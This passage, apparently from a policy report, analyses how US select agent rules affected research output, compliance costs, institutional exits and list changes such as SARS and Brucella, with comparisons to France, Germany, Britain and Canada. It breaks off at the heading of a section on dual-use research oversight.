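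Morse also notes that universities were requiring scientists to pay more of their own salaries from research grants. This is less damaging because *Klebsiella* researchers at the same kinds of university would have faced the same change, so adjusting for the control should remove most of its effect.

The surge in funding is another likely cause. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* put the allergy and infectious disease institute's bioterrorism budget at $270 million in 2002 and between $1.5 billion and $1.75 billion in 2003. Papers appear years after the grants that fund them. Suppose an agency has long spent $10 million a year on a pathogen, and each million leads to ten papers three years later. It then raises spending to $50 million a year. For the first three years only the old grants produce papers, so output stays at 100 a year, or two per million dollars spent. From the fourth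 year it rises to 500. Over six years the agency spends $300 million and 1,800 papers appear, which is six per million instead of ten, even though each million still leads to ten papers eventually.

Any before-and-after comparison of papers and awards will include this effect unless it allows for the delay. The effect is largest when the period after the change is short, and here that period was at most about seven years.

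A surge in funding can also distort the number of papers per dollar when the databases miss some of the money. Anthrax was a small field before 2002, and some papers may have come from work that universities or states funded themselves. Suppose there were 20 such papers a year, and each million dollars of recorded federal funding produced three more. With $2 million of federal funding, there would be 26 papers, or 13 per million. With $20 million, there would be 80, or four per million. The ratio falls by more than two-thirds, even though each federal dollar is as productive as before.

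In the study, anthrax output rose even though papers per dollar fell 5.7-fold, so anthrax funding must have grown more than 5.7-fold. By the same reasoning, Ebola funding must have grown more than 2.3-fold.

The surge in funding may help explain why anthrax research did so much worse than Ebola research under the same rules. Anthrax was the agent in the letters, and if it received the sharper increase in money, the surge would have reduced its papers per dollar more. Another explanation puts more of the blame on the rules. Ebola research already took place in a handful of maximum-containment laboratories with tight control over who entered, so the new requirements may have changed little there, while anthrax laboratories had been more ordinary and had more to build. We can't determine from the published averages which explanation matters more.

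The rules probably made research on these agents meaningfully more expensive. The 1.5-fold figure for Ebola is believable, though the true one could be lower. The 3.7-fold figure for anthrax is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate of what the rules cost.

### The missing comparisons

Research on anthrax and Ebola came under new rules and received a lot of new funding at about the same time. *Klebsiella* research came under no such rules and was not a focus of the biodefence programme. To separate the effects of the rules and the funding, we would need an agent for which research got only one of them.

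Studying many of the agents on the list, such as pathogens that infect sheep, goats or crops, could fill the first gap. Few of them were as prominent as anthrax. If the rules pushed out small laboratories and discouraged newcomers, the effect should be clearest where no large grants were available to offset it. Dias and colleagues studied the two most famous agents, where new researchers were most likely to keep entering.

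Research on harmless anthrax strains and isolated proteins nearly fills the other gap. It could attract biodefence money, often without a certificate. Comparing its papers per dollar with those of live-pathogen work would help isolate the effect of the rules. The comparison would be hard to do well, because one grant can pay for both kinds of work and live-pathogen work needs more expensive laboratories even without the rules.

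Counts of papers also leave out work that never happened. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) lists abandoned research, lost training opportunities, and the loss of an institution's ability to work with select agents among the indirect costs of the rules. Eight years after the Carnegie Mellon study, it was still identifying the data that would have to be collected to measure these costs.

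### Newcomers since 2012

The study predates both the Tier 1 rules of 2012 and the long decline in the number of registered entities. Its findings on entry and decentralisation therefore describe a field that was still expanding with the help of federal money. No later study appears to repeat its comparison of authors, networks and papers per dollar for the period of the Tier 1 rules and the decline.

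The number of people approved to handle select agents is a rough substitute for a count of new researchers. Approvals last three years, so if all the holders of the 9,225 approvals in force in 2024 had stayed at the same institution, about 3,075 approvals would have come up for renewal that year. The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210, so at least about 1,100 probably went to people who were new or had changed institution. The true number is likely higher, because people who leave do not renew. The same calculation for 2016 gives about 760.

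These estimates assume that renewals are spread evenly over the years and happen on time. If people usually renew three months early, the figures fall to about 850 and 470. Both figures also include technicians, support staff and people returning after a break, so they are not counts of new scientists.

Even the lower figures are far larger than the number of new institutions, which was one in 2016 and seven in 2024. Nearly all the people who entered the field in those years must have joined an institution that already had a certificate, as the fixed-cost model predicted. But the newcomers did not fully replace those who left, and the number of approved people fell by about 35% between September 2009 and the end of 2024.

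## Which institutions left, and why?

Institutions that paid for security and vetting out of their own budgets found it hardest to stay registered. State public health laboratories, veterinary diagnostic laboratories, some universities and some drug companies gave up their registration. Contract research organisations, which do laboratory studies for paying clients, could pass the cost on to those clients, and they took over some of the work that others dropped. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which are more useful for learning why a laboratory left than for estimating how many left for the same reason.

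### The exit before the first count

Institutions that gave up their agents in 2003 never appeared on the register, but the CDC estimated in its 2005 rule that about 200 had transferred or destroyed their agents instead of registering. It had 350 registered entities by then, so more than a third of the institutions holding regulated agents seem to have left at the start. The estimate is rough, but it makes both extremes of the 2002 forecasts look wrong, because the number that left was neither negligible nor close to a thousand.

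The CDC expected 817 registrations and got 323, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandians propose plan to simplify security measures for bioresearch*. Jennifer Gaudioso and Reynolds Salerno, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, attributed the shortfall to the cost of rules that required the same security for every listed agent. The CDC said it had notified anyone who might conceivably be affected, including users of Botox, and that most of the missing registrants turned out not to need a certificate.

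The CDC's explanation probably accounts for more of the gap. The CDC expected to register 817 institutions and eventually registered 350, a difference of 467. If about 200 of those 467 gave up their agents, the other 267 or so had nothing to register. But 200 departures is a lot for a field of this size.

The CDC thought most of the departures did no harm to research. It gave three typical cases: researchers who had finished the work their grants paid for, universities that continued their research at fewer sites, and hospitals that had used an agent only for quality tests and could switch to another organism. If an institution did abandon a line of research, the CDC expected other universities to pick it up. That is a reasonable defence of the rule's effect on output, but the field would still become more concentrated, since the same research would continue in fewer places. The CDC was also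 judging its own rule, and it did not say how many of the 200 fitted each case.

### The argument over the price

The government first estimated that the rules would cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year, according to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* (December 2002). Universities told the CDC that this was too low. They estimated $1 million to $4 million in the first year, then nearly $100,000 to $700,000 a year, and compared these figures with a CDC figure of $153,000 a year.

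The two sides' estimates were closer than they look. The CDC's figure is an annualised cost, which spreads the first year's spending over 20 years at 7% interest. If a university spends $1 million in the first year and $100,000 in every later year, the extra $900,000 comes to about $80,000 a year over 20 years, so the annualised cost is about $180,000. The $4 million estimate came from a state university system with ten schools, and the CDC pointed out that dividing that sum among five or six of the schools would give a figure close to its own.

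Annualised figures spread the cost over years, but a laboratory has to find most of the money before it can start, and it can't recover what it spent on walls and alarms if it later leaves. An incumbent has already built them and only has to pay for upkeep. The same security requirement is therefore a bigger obstacle to a newcomer than to an incumbent deciding whether to stay, which fits the very low rate of entry since 2015.

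After seeing who registered, the CDC revised its estimate of the annual cost to between $15,300 and $170,000 per facility. It also reported that about five people had access at small facilities and a hundred or more at some large ones. If the smallest facilities had the lowest cost and the largest had the highest, a small one paid about $3,100 per person and a large one about $1,700. That is a mild disadvantage for small facilities. If the whole cost were fixed, the small facility would pay 20 times as much per person as the large one.

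These estimates may understate the problem. The CDC assumed that many laboratories already did most of what the rule required, and it left out indirect effects such as lost research. The estimates also predate the Tier 1 rules, which added several costs that are no lower for smaller laboratories.

### Which costs fell hardest on small laboratories

*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) gives the best account of the later costs. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific led the study for a project sponsored by the US Air Force Academy. The team spoke to researchers, safety officers, diagnostic laboratories, companies and local health officials, mostly about the rule changes of 2012 and 2017. The table combines the study's figures with the security estimates that universities sent to the CDC.

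| Cost | Reported size | What it grows with | Who usually paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers, alarms and cameras | $300,000–$400,000 for partial upgrades, plus upkeep | Rooms and sites | The institution |
| Vetting for Tier 1 agents | Can exceed $2,000 per person | People with access | The institution |
| Validating inactivation methods | About $100,000 to several million dollars | Agents and methods | Research grants |
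| Paperwork | Up to 20–25% of one researcher's time | Partly fixed for each laboratory | Researchers and safety staff |
| Penalties for mistakes | Fines or prosecution | Samples and records | The institution or the individual |

Physical security is the clearest fixed cost. Berger and colleagues found that maintaining the equipment cost about as much as buying and installing it. Research institutions with Defense Department funding had already had to install strict security before 2012, so the Tier 1 rules cost these incumbents little or nothing extra. Veterinary diagnostic laboratories were at the other extreme, because their buildings were about 40 years old on average and many would have needed major work.

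An institution pays to vet everyone who could reach the agents, not just those who work with them, so the per-person cost favours small laboratories less than it otherwise would. Many universities rearranged their laboratories after 2012 to reduce the number of people who needed vetting. Diagnostic laboratories often couldn't, because their staff share open rooms and need the high-containment space for many kinds of test. Suppose 40 people work in a building, four of them on Tier 1 agents, and vetting costs $2,000 per person. A university that can wall off the four pays $8,000, while an open-plan laboratory pays $80,000 for the same amount of Tier 1 work. Both also pay a fixed cost to set up the programme, which can involve lawyers, health services, human resources and the local police. Some institutions add a yearly review by a psychiatrist.

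The cost of validating inactivation methods depends on how many agents and methods a laboratory uses. Once a method is approved, ten researchers can use it for the same validation cost as one, so the cost per experiment falls as the laboratory does more work. The lower figure in the table covers two agents that need only moderate containment, while the highest figures cover several methods on each of several agents.

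Viruses caused the most trouble. A laboratory normally shows that a virus is dead by adding the treated sample to living cells and looking for infection. But the chemicals that kill the virus also poison the cells, so the laboratory has to dilute the sample first, and the test may then miss a small amount of surviving virus. The government asked for a risk "as low as realistically possible" without saying how low that was, and some university safety committees were reluctant to approve anything. Nearly a year after the rule, several virus laboratories still had no approved method, so they could not take killed samples out of containment for further study. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) had objected that a proposed testing requirement would waste scarce specimens and take too much technical time.

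The paperwork figure is one researcher's estimate, so it is a poor guide to the average. The burden is plausibly heavy, though, because safety departments at several institutions hired extra staff after 2012 and kept them busy. A large university can give much of this work to a compliance office, while in a small laboratory it falls on the lead scientist. Some of the paperwork arose because inspectors interpreted the same rule differently from year to year, so laboratories had to rewrite protocols and plans.

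The cost of penalties is harder to estimate. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who was told to clear out specimens and kept some that contained anthrax. His professor assumed he had destroyed them all. Prosecutors charged him under the PATRIOT Act with unjustified possession of a select agent, although his supervisors explained that saving specimens was ordinary practice in his field. Berger and colleagues heard that fear of fines for documentation mistakes was one reason several veterinary laboratories gave up registration. Large institutions can have the same fear, but they can afford to hire someone to prevent the mistakes.

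### Who could pass the cost on

Berger and colleagues concluded that the cost of physical security was a major reason many universities, diagnostic laboratories and drug developers closed their select agent programmes. Many laboratories let their registration lapse after the 2005 rule, and others left after the Tier 1 rules. The first wave shows in the CDC's register, which shrank from 350 entities in March 2005 to 324 in May 2008.

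Public health and veterinary laboratories were in the worst position because they paid for most of their own buildings from tight budgets, often couldn't limit access, and tested for select agents as only a small part of their work. Public health laboratories could get a little federal preparedness money for security, but veterinary laboratories could get none. Several gave up their Tier 1 agents or their registration altogether. Some unregistered veterinary laboratories even stopped testing for select agents, although the law lets them do diagnostic work, because they worried about the reporting duties and about liability during an outbreak.

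Universities also had no federal grants to maintain security equipment. The government did pay, directly or indirectly, for security at its own laboratories and at the two national biocontainment laboratories it had helped universities build. Even with that support, registration and training require a "substantial investment of administrative resources," according to *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, an account by the federally supported laboratories.

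Money explains the exits of state and local laboratories fairly well, but it hardly explains the federal ones. Of the 350 entities that the CDC had registered by March 2005, 104 were state or local laboratories, and the joint register listed only 66 such laboratories at the end of 2024. But the number of federal institutions also fell, from 61 to 31, although they had government backing. Private non-profits fell from 35 to 12 and universities from 105 to 82, while there were 39 companies at both dates. The 2005 figures leave out institutions registered only with the agriculture department, so the real declines were probably larger.

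Departing institutions usually told the government that they no longer needed the agents, a less dramatic reason than those given in the interviews. Both accounts can be true. For example, if a university's only plague researcher moves to another subject because of the paperwork, the university no longer needs plague bacteria.

### The companies that gained

Small and medium-sized drug developers rarely built their own select agent laboratories. To test a vaccine against anthrax, they paid a contract research organisation to vaccinate animals and expose them to the bacteria. Berger and colleagues found that at least one large drug company had closed some of its laboratories and begun outsourcing, largely because of the cost of security. The cost of vetting staff also contributed to at least one such decision.

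The contractors paid for the guards and the vetting, then charged higher fees. Their clients passed those fees on to the government, which funds most of the development of drugs and vaccines against select agents. Industry as a whole therefore bore little of the cost, and the government got less research unless its biodefence budget grew to match.

This may help explain why fewer companies are registered than in 2017 while the average registered company has more approved people, but the figures would look similar if one manufacturer had expanded for another reason.

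Outsourcing concentrates the handling of live agents in fewer companies, but it also lets a start-up have a promising vaccine tested without its own certificate. The start-up's auditors can visit the contractor without clearance, as long as they stay out of the rooms where the agents are. However, the start-up depends on the contractors' prices and waiting lists. Academic researchers have less access to outsourcing because it works best for standard animal studies that a client can specify in advance and pay for.

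### What newcomers ran into

New employees can do little with select agents until the FBI finishes checking them, because an approved person has to escort them the whole time. Berger and colleagues reported waits of one to a few months for US citizens and much longer for many foreigners, whose records are harder to check. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they couldn't afford to pay people to wait. One large university veterinary laboratory decided not to register, partly because it often hired the spouses of foreign students as technicians.

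New researchers wait longest to work independently in maximum containment laboratories. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, reported that background investigations took 3 to 24 months and health screening took one to two months or more. Newcomers then trained with a mentor until a committee allowed them to work alone. The select agent rules explain only part of this wait. The longest investigations were for top secret clearances, which some government laboratories required and many universities did not, and people learning to handle Ebola virus should be supervised whatever the rules require.

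Delays hurt people at the start of their careers most. According to Berger and colleagues, a doctorate involving select agents took one to two years longer than average. They cite no data, and the figure may be an impression from the interviews. New professors spent their first years on plans and paperwork when they needed to publish to win a permanent post. Established scientists can survive a slow year more easily, so delays favour incumbents even where the rules treat everyone alike.

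Visiting scientists also became rarer. Most institutions put visitors through their own vetting, even if the visitors already had approval at home. Several research institutions sharply cut or ended their visitor programmes. This closed off an easy way into the field, because a scientist at an unregistered university could otherwise have learned the techniques at a registered one.

Closures also tended to be permanent. People at institutions that had shut their programmes said that a new professor who wanted to work on select agents would probably not be enough reason to reopen. Several universities had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years but were still hiring people to study tuberculosis and other unlisted organisms that need similar containment. This suggests that the reluctance was specific to select agents rather than to high-containment work in general, but it doesn't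 show whether the universities were put off by the rules or were following the grant money.

### What the surveys asked

Three surveys and studies from the rules' first years give a broader view than the interviews, though not by much.

Sandia National Laboratories surveyed select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005 about the direct and indirect costs of the rules. Morse reports that more than 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had used research money for security upgrades. He does not give the number of respondents, so it is hard to know how reliable the percentages are. The main complaints in a 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a think tank, were the cost and time of security upgrades, bureaucracy, the tedium of listing every sample, and barriers to working with foreigners. Morse gives neither a sample size nor percentages for that study.

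*Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety* (Sutton, 2009) has the clearest method of the surveys. In 2007 and 2008, Sutton emailed 509 scientists who led or co-led biodefence projects across the United States, and 198 (39%) replied. When asked, 93.4% said the government should regulate select agents. Many wanted more specific rules, particularly about training, and about a quarter thought the inventory requirement was not useful at all.

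Sutton also asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how worried they were about accidentally breaking the rules and damaging their careers, and 64% chose 3 or higher. When she asked about injury or death at work, 84% chose 3 or lower. She presented these results as near mirror images, but the contrast comes partly from counting a 3 as high concern on the first question and low concern on the second. A fairer comparison for the 64% is everyone who chose 3 or higher for injury or death, which is the 16% who chose 4 or 5 plus those who chose 3.

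The 93.4% counts against the idea that researchers simply dislike regulation, but it is weaker evidence that the rules were affordable. Sutton surveyed people who still had biodefence funding, so the survey missed anyone who had left the field because of the rules. It also predates the Tier 1 requirements. And even if a scientist supports regulation in principle, their university may decide that compliance costs too much.

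The interviews have the opposite limitation. Berger and colleagues wanted to identify the kinds of cost that rules can impose, and warned that they had interviewed too few people to say how common each one was. Their statement that "multiple" laboratories left could mean three or thirty. People who closed a programme may also find it easier to blame the government than a lost grant or a weak project. The study is good evidence that every cost in the table drove some decisions, but it doesn't show which cost drove the most.

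### Destroyed collections

Some scientists left the field by destroying their microbes. Strains collected over decades can be impossible to replace, because microbes evolve and the outbreaks they came from are over. Destroying a collection is therefore harder to reverse than letting a certificate lapse.

The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall surveyed colleagues across the country and documented 13 episodes involving viruses, bacteria and fungi. Imperiale said in KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011) that the survey could not show how widespread the practice was and might have missed many cases. The National Academies' *Research with Select Agents and Toxins* (2016) drew the stronger conclusion from the same work that the rules had led to the loss of many collections and irreplaceable samples.

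Morse was more doubtful, pointing out that collections had been disappearing before the rules for lack of steady funding, and that nobody knew how many. He also wrote that the government had worked hard to find new homes for collections their owners no longer wanted. The CDC estimated that about 200 institutions transferred or destroyed their agents. This gives a rough ceiling for the number that destroyed everything in 2003, but the estimate doesn't separate destruction from transfer. The true number could be close to Imperiale and Casadevall's 13 or several times higher.

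Less visibly, researchers also lost access to strains from patients. Hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient often destroy the sample because that is easier than sending it to a registered entity. The National Academies described this as routine and said it had led to a shortage of recent strains. Wilkie, in *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*, gave the example of John Galgiani at the University of Arizona, who was trying to explain an epidemic of Valley fever, a lung disease caused by fungi that were then on the list. Laboratories that used to send him strains from patients had begun destroying them.

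In 2005 the CDC began to allow unregistered institutions to hand over valuable material case by case, after a commenter warned that it would otherwise be destroyed. The main deadline had passed more than a year earlier. Institutions that kept their collections through 2003 now hold strains that a newcomer may be unable to get elsewhere. To get them, the newcomer needs both a certificate and a holder willing to share.

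## Were the rules the cause?

The rules almost certainly pushed some institutions out of the field, but they may not explain most of the decline since 2015. Institutions also leave when grants end or scientists change subject. The best way to separate these causes is to study changes to the list of select agents, because they change the law for one pathogen but not for similar ones.

To blame the rules for a fall, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without them. The register can't supply that comparison, since without the rules there would be no register. Researchers need a measure that exists whether or not a pathogen is on the list, such as papers, grants or new hires. They can then compare a newly listed pathogen with a similar unlisted one over the same years:

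effect = (listed after − listed before) − (unlisted after − unlisted before)

Suppose papers on the newly listed virus fall from 40 a year to 20, while papers on the unlisted one fall from 40 to 32. The effect of listing is −20 − (−8) = −12 papers a year. Something that affected research on both viruses, such as a budget cut, accounts for the other eight lost papers. This is only right if nothing else affected research on just one of the two viruses.

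An unchanged rule can shrink a field, but it shouldn't keep shrinking it forever. Most of the main requirements date from 2003 and 2012, yet institutions were still leaving years later. They may have been slow to respond. A university that finds the rules too expensive might keep its certificate until its plague researcher retires or its alarms need replacing. The drop in departures since 2015 fits either a slow response to the 2012 revision or the aftermath of a spending boom. An unchanged rule can, however, deter newcomers every year.

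### Other explanations for the decline

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Less biodefence money | Institutions leave soon after their grants end | Dates of withdrawals and of grants |
| Fading scientific interest | Research on the same pathogens also shrinks abroad | Papers by pathogen and country |
| Agents leaving the list | Departures cluster around list changes | Agents on each departing institution's certificate |
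| Changes in counting | The register shrinks but the number of institutions publishing does not | The register compared with papers, plus a record of mergers |

Funding is the hardest of these to separate from the rules, because both changed at nearly the same time. Automatic federal budget cuts reduced the National Institutes of Health's budget by about 5% in March 2013, a month before a deadline for complying with the 2012 revision of the rules. Berger and colleagues warned that most earlier studies did not separate the rules' effects from those of changes in research funding.

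Two patterns in the register suggest that the rules were not the main cause of the decline after 2015. Federal institutions declined most, despite their government backing, and institutions with Tier 1 agents, which face the strictest rules, declined slightly less than the rest. If the cost of compliance were driving most departures, Tier 1 institutions should have left faster. This evidence isn't decisive, because Tier 1 institutions may have more money, and those least able to comply may have left before 2015.

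Berger and colleagues list three reasons that institutions gave, drawn from the annual reports for 2015 and 2016: they had changed their research focus, had transferred the work to another institution, or wanted to reduce administrative burden. Only the last is directly about the rules, though the rules could also have led to the other two.

Inconsistent counting explains little of the fall in the number of registered institutions. The health department's final rule in the Federal Register (2024) gives 236 registered entities in July 2024. But the Federal Select Agent Program had 226 at the start of that year, and adding all seven entities that registered during the year gives at most 233. The two counts must therefore differ in method or contain an error. Although the discrepancy of at least three is large relative to the year's net change of four, it is small relative to the fall of 61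 since 2015.

The count of approved people is a less reliable guide to the effect of the 2012 revision, because the revision also shortened approvals from five years to three. Morse gives at least 13,171 approved people for the end of 2012, only 3% below the figure for September 2009, and 9,663 for the end of 2016, a further drop of 27%. Someone who left halfway through a five-year approval could stay in the count for another two and a half years, compared with one and a half under a three-year approval. If 1,000 people left each year and nobody reported it, the shorter approvals alone would eventually remove 1,000 names, more than a quarter of the drop after 2012. Institutions must report departures, so the real effect should be smaller.

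### The SARS virus joins the list

The 2012 revision added the coronavirus that causes SARS, the respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003. Laboratories were already working on the virus, so its listing is a useful test of how the rules affect incumbents. Berger and colleagues reported that many SARS researchers closed their programmes and moved to unlisted pathogens. One researcher switched mainly to avoid the paperwork, which she knew from earlier work on another select agent.

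SARS was not a Tier 1 agent, so these researchers were leaving to avoid the ordinary requirements. If the reports are right, even those can drive out people who already have a working laboratory.

But coronavirus specialists also had a scientific reason to switch from SARS to another virus. In September 2012, scientists reported a dangerous new coronavirus, which causes MERS and was not on the list. SARS had caused no known human cases since 2004, so interest in it may have been fading anyway. Figures from after October 2014 would also reflect the government's decision that month to pause funding for some experiments on SARS, MERS and influenza viruses.

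Comparing American SARS papers with foreign ones would remove much of the effect of MERS, which drew scientists in many countries. Work on isolated SARS proteins offers another comparison, because it doesn't require the live virus. If the rules mattered, American live-virus research should have fallen relative to both.

A study would also need to follow individual authors. A scientist who moves from SARS to MERS has left select agent research but still studies coronaviruses, perhaps in the same laboratory. Such moves can double the apparent effect of the rules. If ten papers a year shift from SARS to MERS, a study that uses MERS as the unlisted comparison would measure an effect of 20, because SARS loses ten papers and MERS gains ten.

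The programme could directly count the institutions that gave up the SARS virus. Holders had to notify the CDC before full compliance was due, so comparing those notifications with later registrations would show which institutions dropped out. The comparison would miss any that destroyed their stocks before they had to notify.

### Valley fever leaves it

In October 2012 the government also removed *Coccidioides*, the fungi that cause Valley fever, from the list. The general budget cuts of 2013 affected research on both SARS and Valley fever. If research on one shrank while research on the other grew, those cuts are unlikely to explain the difference.

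The agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which helps run the select agent programme, said that researchers did more work on Valley fever after the delisting and that this led to better public information about the disease. APHIS made this claim in its final rule on later list changes, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), but gave no counts of papers or grants. It also noted that climate change was contributing to the disease in California, and a spreading disease tends to attract research whatever the rules.

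So MERS may have drawn scientists away from SARS, and the spread of Valley fever drew them towards *Coccidioides*. Both coincidences would make the rules look more harmful than they were.

### What *Brucella* can show

Five agents were removed from the list on 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. They were three species of *Brucella*, African horse sickness virus, and *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, which infects plants.

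*Brucella* is the most informative of these because so many institutions held it. In July 2024, 112 of the 236 registered entities had approval for at least one of the three species, but only three had approval for nothing else. In the Federal Register, the CDC predicted that those three would give up their certificates and the other 109 would amend theirs. Delisting *Brucella* should therefore shrink the register by little more than 1%. Delisting could matter more for agents that are the only ones many institutions hold, but it looks like a weak explanation for the overall decline.

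The programme's 2025 count is still missing, so we don't know whether registrations fell as predicted. A fall of about three would fit the forecast, while a much larger one would need another explanation.

A better test is whether new institutions take up *Brucella* research after its delisting in 2025. The recommended containment is still biosafety level 3, so a laboratory still needs an expensive facility. Comparing *Brucella* research before and after delisting can therefore separate the effect of the select agent rules from the effect of high containment, which the Carnegie Mellon comparison with *Klebsiella* could not do.

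On the same day, the two departments gave very different impressions of how burdensome the rules had been. The CDC estimated the one-time cost of registering at $29,069, assuming an official spent 12 hours a week on the application for eight months at $75.70 an hour. It doubled wages to cover benefits and overheads when estimating the cost of its own staff, and doing the same here gives about $58,000. Neither figure includes barriers, alarms or vetting. The CDC expected only minimal savings for the three institutions likely to leave.

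APHIS, by contrast, wrote that very few laboratories could do *Brucella* research because of the facilities that listing required. It added that the rules had effectively prohibited vaccine trials that mix vaccinated animals with naturally infected ones. Shipping one select agent between states could cost a few thousand dollars, while moving *Brucella* now requires a $150 permit and cheaper transport.

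"Very few laboratories" is hard to reconcile with 112 approvals, unless many institutions kept *Brucella* mainly for diagnosis or storage. But both departments could be right about the savings, because they had different institutions in mind. The 109 entities that stay registered for other agents save little, while an outsider avoids the whole cost of joining the programme. If the rules were keeping institutions out, most of the response should come from newcomers. Since newcomers no longer have to register, the evidence of them should be in papers, grants and perhaps APHIS permits.

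A surge in *Brucella* research after delisting would still overstate how much the rules hold back research on a typical agent, because the government did not choose *Brucella* for delisting at random. Since 2018 the law has required the agriculture department to consider whether listing an agent would seriously hold back research on the disease. When the CDC asked for comments in 2020, 325 of the 335 it received supported removing at least one *Brucella* species. Commenters on the later proposal linked the rules to fewer people entering the field. People probably campaigned hardest where they thought the rules did most harm. Some researchers may also have postponed projects once the government raised the possibility of delisting, which would lower the figures for the period before it.

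A fairer comparison would use agents that the government considered removing but kept, such as Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus and the Pasteur strain of anthrax. APHIS said in its January 2024 proposal, which has the same title as the final rule, that it had received objections to removing either of them.

Some list changes don't help test whether stricter rules made institutions leave. Nipah virus moved up to Tier 1 in 2025, but all eight institutions registered for it already held another Tier 1 agent. They were already meeting the extra requirements, so the change gave them no new reason to leave.

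### Tuberculosis, and a larger study

Funding may explain why the universities that hired few or no select agent researchers kept hiring for tuberculosis. Tuberculosis research needs similar containment, but the disease kills more than a million people a year and the research has funders with no interest in biodefence. Berger and colleagues had no figures on hiring, so the size of the difference between the two fields is also unknown.

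Any single comparison can mislead because of a coincidence like MERS. An econometric study could reduce this risk by combining many list changes in one equation:

log(papers) = pathogen effect + year effect + β × listed

The pathogen effect covers lasting differences between pathogens, such as anthrax attracting more research than Nipah virus. The year effect covers anything that changes research on all the pathogens at once. "Listed" is 1 in years when a pathogen is on the list and 0 otherwise, so β measures the change associated with listing. A β of −0.3, for example, would mean about 26% fewer papers.

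Such a study could also use the dates when particular strains became exempt. Morse lists a weakened strain of the bacterium that causes melioidosis, exempt since 2010, and all strains of *Francisella novicida*, a relative of the tularaemia bacterium, exempt since October 2014. But institutions request exemptions for strains they want to use, so research on those strains might have grown anyway.

### Other countries

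France has stricter rules. Goossens (2024), *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*, is a personal account of anthrax research at the Paris institute, where he worked. French laboratories must declare, track and store under restricted access any sample that might contain a stretch of anthrax DNA longer than 500 base pairs (DNA "letters"). In 2023 the maximum penalty was seven years in prison and a €750,000 fine. Many scientists did not want to take on the tracking and surveillance, and France lost part of its microbial collections. In 2015 the Institut Pasteur decided to end its anthrax research.

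The rules alone do not explain that decision. Goossens also describes scarce money, a shift to projects lasting two or three years, and new regulations on animal research, high containment and genetic modification. The institute had also stopped most of its anthrax work from the early 1970s until 1986, long before the modern rules. His account is good evidence that the rules made the work harder, but weak evidence that the work would have continued without them.

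Germany did not introduce new biosecurity legislation after 2001. According to Morse, it relied on biosafety laws dating back to 1900, which had long required scientists to hold a state licence to work with dangerous pathogens. Germany is therefore an example of steady regulation, not of a lack of regulation. The American select agent rules cover anthrax but not tuberculosis, so American scientists can avoid them by switching from one to the other. German scientists gain much less by switching, because Germany regulates every pathogen in the two highest risk groups, which include both. If the American rules caused scientists to switch, anthrax research should have shrunk relative to tuberculosis research in the United States but not in Germany.

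The United Kingdom passed a law in 2001 that tightened access to 82 pathogens and toxins and gave the government power to vet laboratory staff. If British biodefence spending grew much less than American spending, researchers could use the British case to study the effect of new rules without a large increase in funding.

Canada is harder to classify. Morse groups it with Germany, but Goossens cites a working document that lists Canada, France and Singapore as the three countries with highly stringent rules. The two may differ because Morse relied on a 2009 report, and Canada's new licensing law did not come fully into force until December 2015. A before-and-after comparison of Canada could also be useful, because the law took full effect well after the biodefence boom.

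Morse gives no counts of laboratories or papers for these countries, so his account can't show whether their research held up better than America's. In the figures he cites, France had 37 agents on its list, fewer than half the British number, but the length of a country's list doesn't measure how strict its rules are.

### How much to blame on the rules

The rules have almost certainly raised the cost of research, since somebody has to pay for the guards, vetting and paperwork. The size of the increase is far less certain, and the 1.5-fold figure for Ebola papers remains the most believable estimate.

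The rules also almost certainly caused some institutions to leave. The best evidence is the departures that came as new requirements took effect, such as the 200 or so before the first count. Some of those institutions had little further use for their agents, but a deadline forced them to decide. The reports from SARS researchers also suggest that the rules caused departures. The evidence is weaker for departures since 2015; the rules probably contributed, but the chance that they caused most of them is roughly even.

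The rules probably also keep out some new institutions. Berger and colleagues found that security costs had deterred unregistered institutions from joining or rejoining. This is consistent with there being only about two new registrations a year over a decade. But nobody knows how many institutions would have wanted to join under lighter rules, and *Brucella* may provide the first good estimate. There is much less reason to think the rules kept out individual researchers, at least while biodefence funding was growing.

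The evidence is weakest on concentration. The rules have probably concentrated the field a little, since fixed costs favour large institutions and some departing institutions handed their work to others. The effect could be large, but there is no good evidence that it is without data on each institution's share of the work.

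## Did dual-use research oversight change who does the work?

The select agent rules control which institutions may hold a dangerous pathogen, while separate federal policies control which experiments the government will fund. The funding policies have led some scientists to abandon lines of research, but there is little evidence that they have moved work from small institutions to large ones.

The earliest oversight policies covered dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Later policies covered gain-of-function research. In biology, that phrase can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, but in this debate it usually means making a pathogen deadlier or more contagious.

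### Reviewing projects instead of institutions

An institution needs a certificate to keep plague bacteria, whoever funds the work. Dual-use review instead deals with one project at a time, and the government enforces it through the terms of federal grants. The review generally does not cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The executive branch needs authority from Congress to regulate research that private organisations fund and carry out (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Congress did legislate on enhanced pathogens in December 2022, but only for federally funded proposals. A company can therefore avoid review by paying for its own experiments, while an academic who depends on federal grants cannot.

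### From fifteen agents to a general ban

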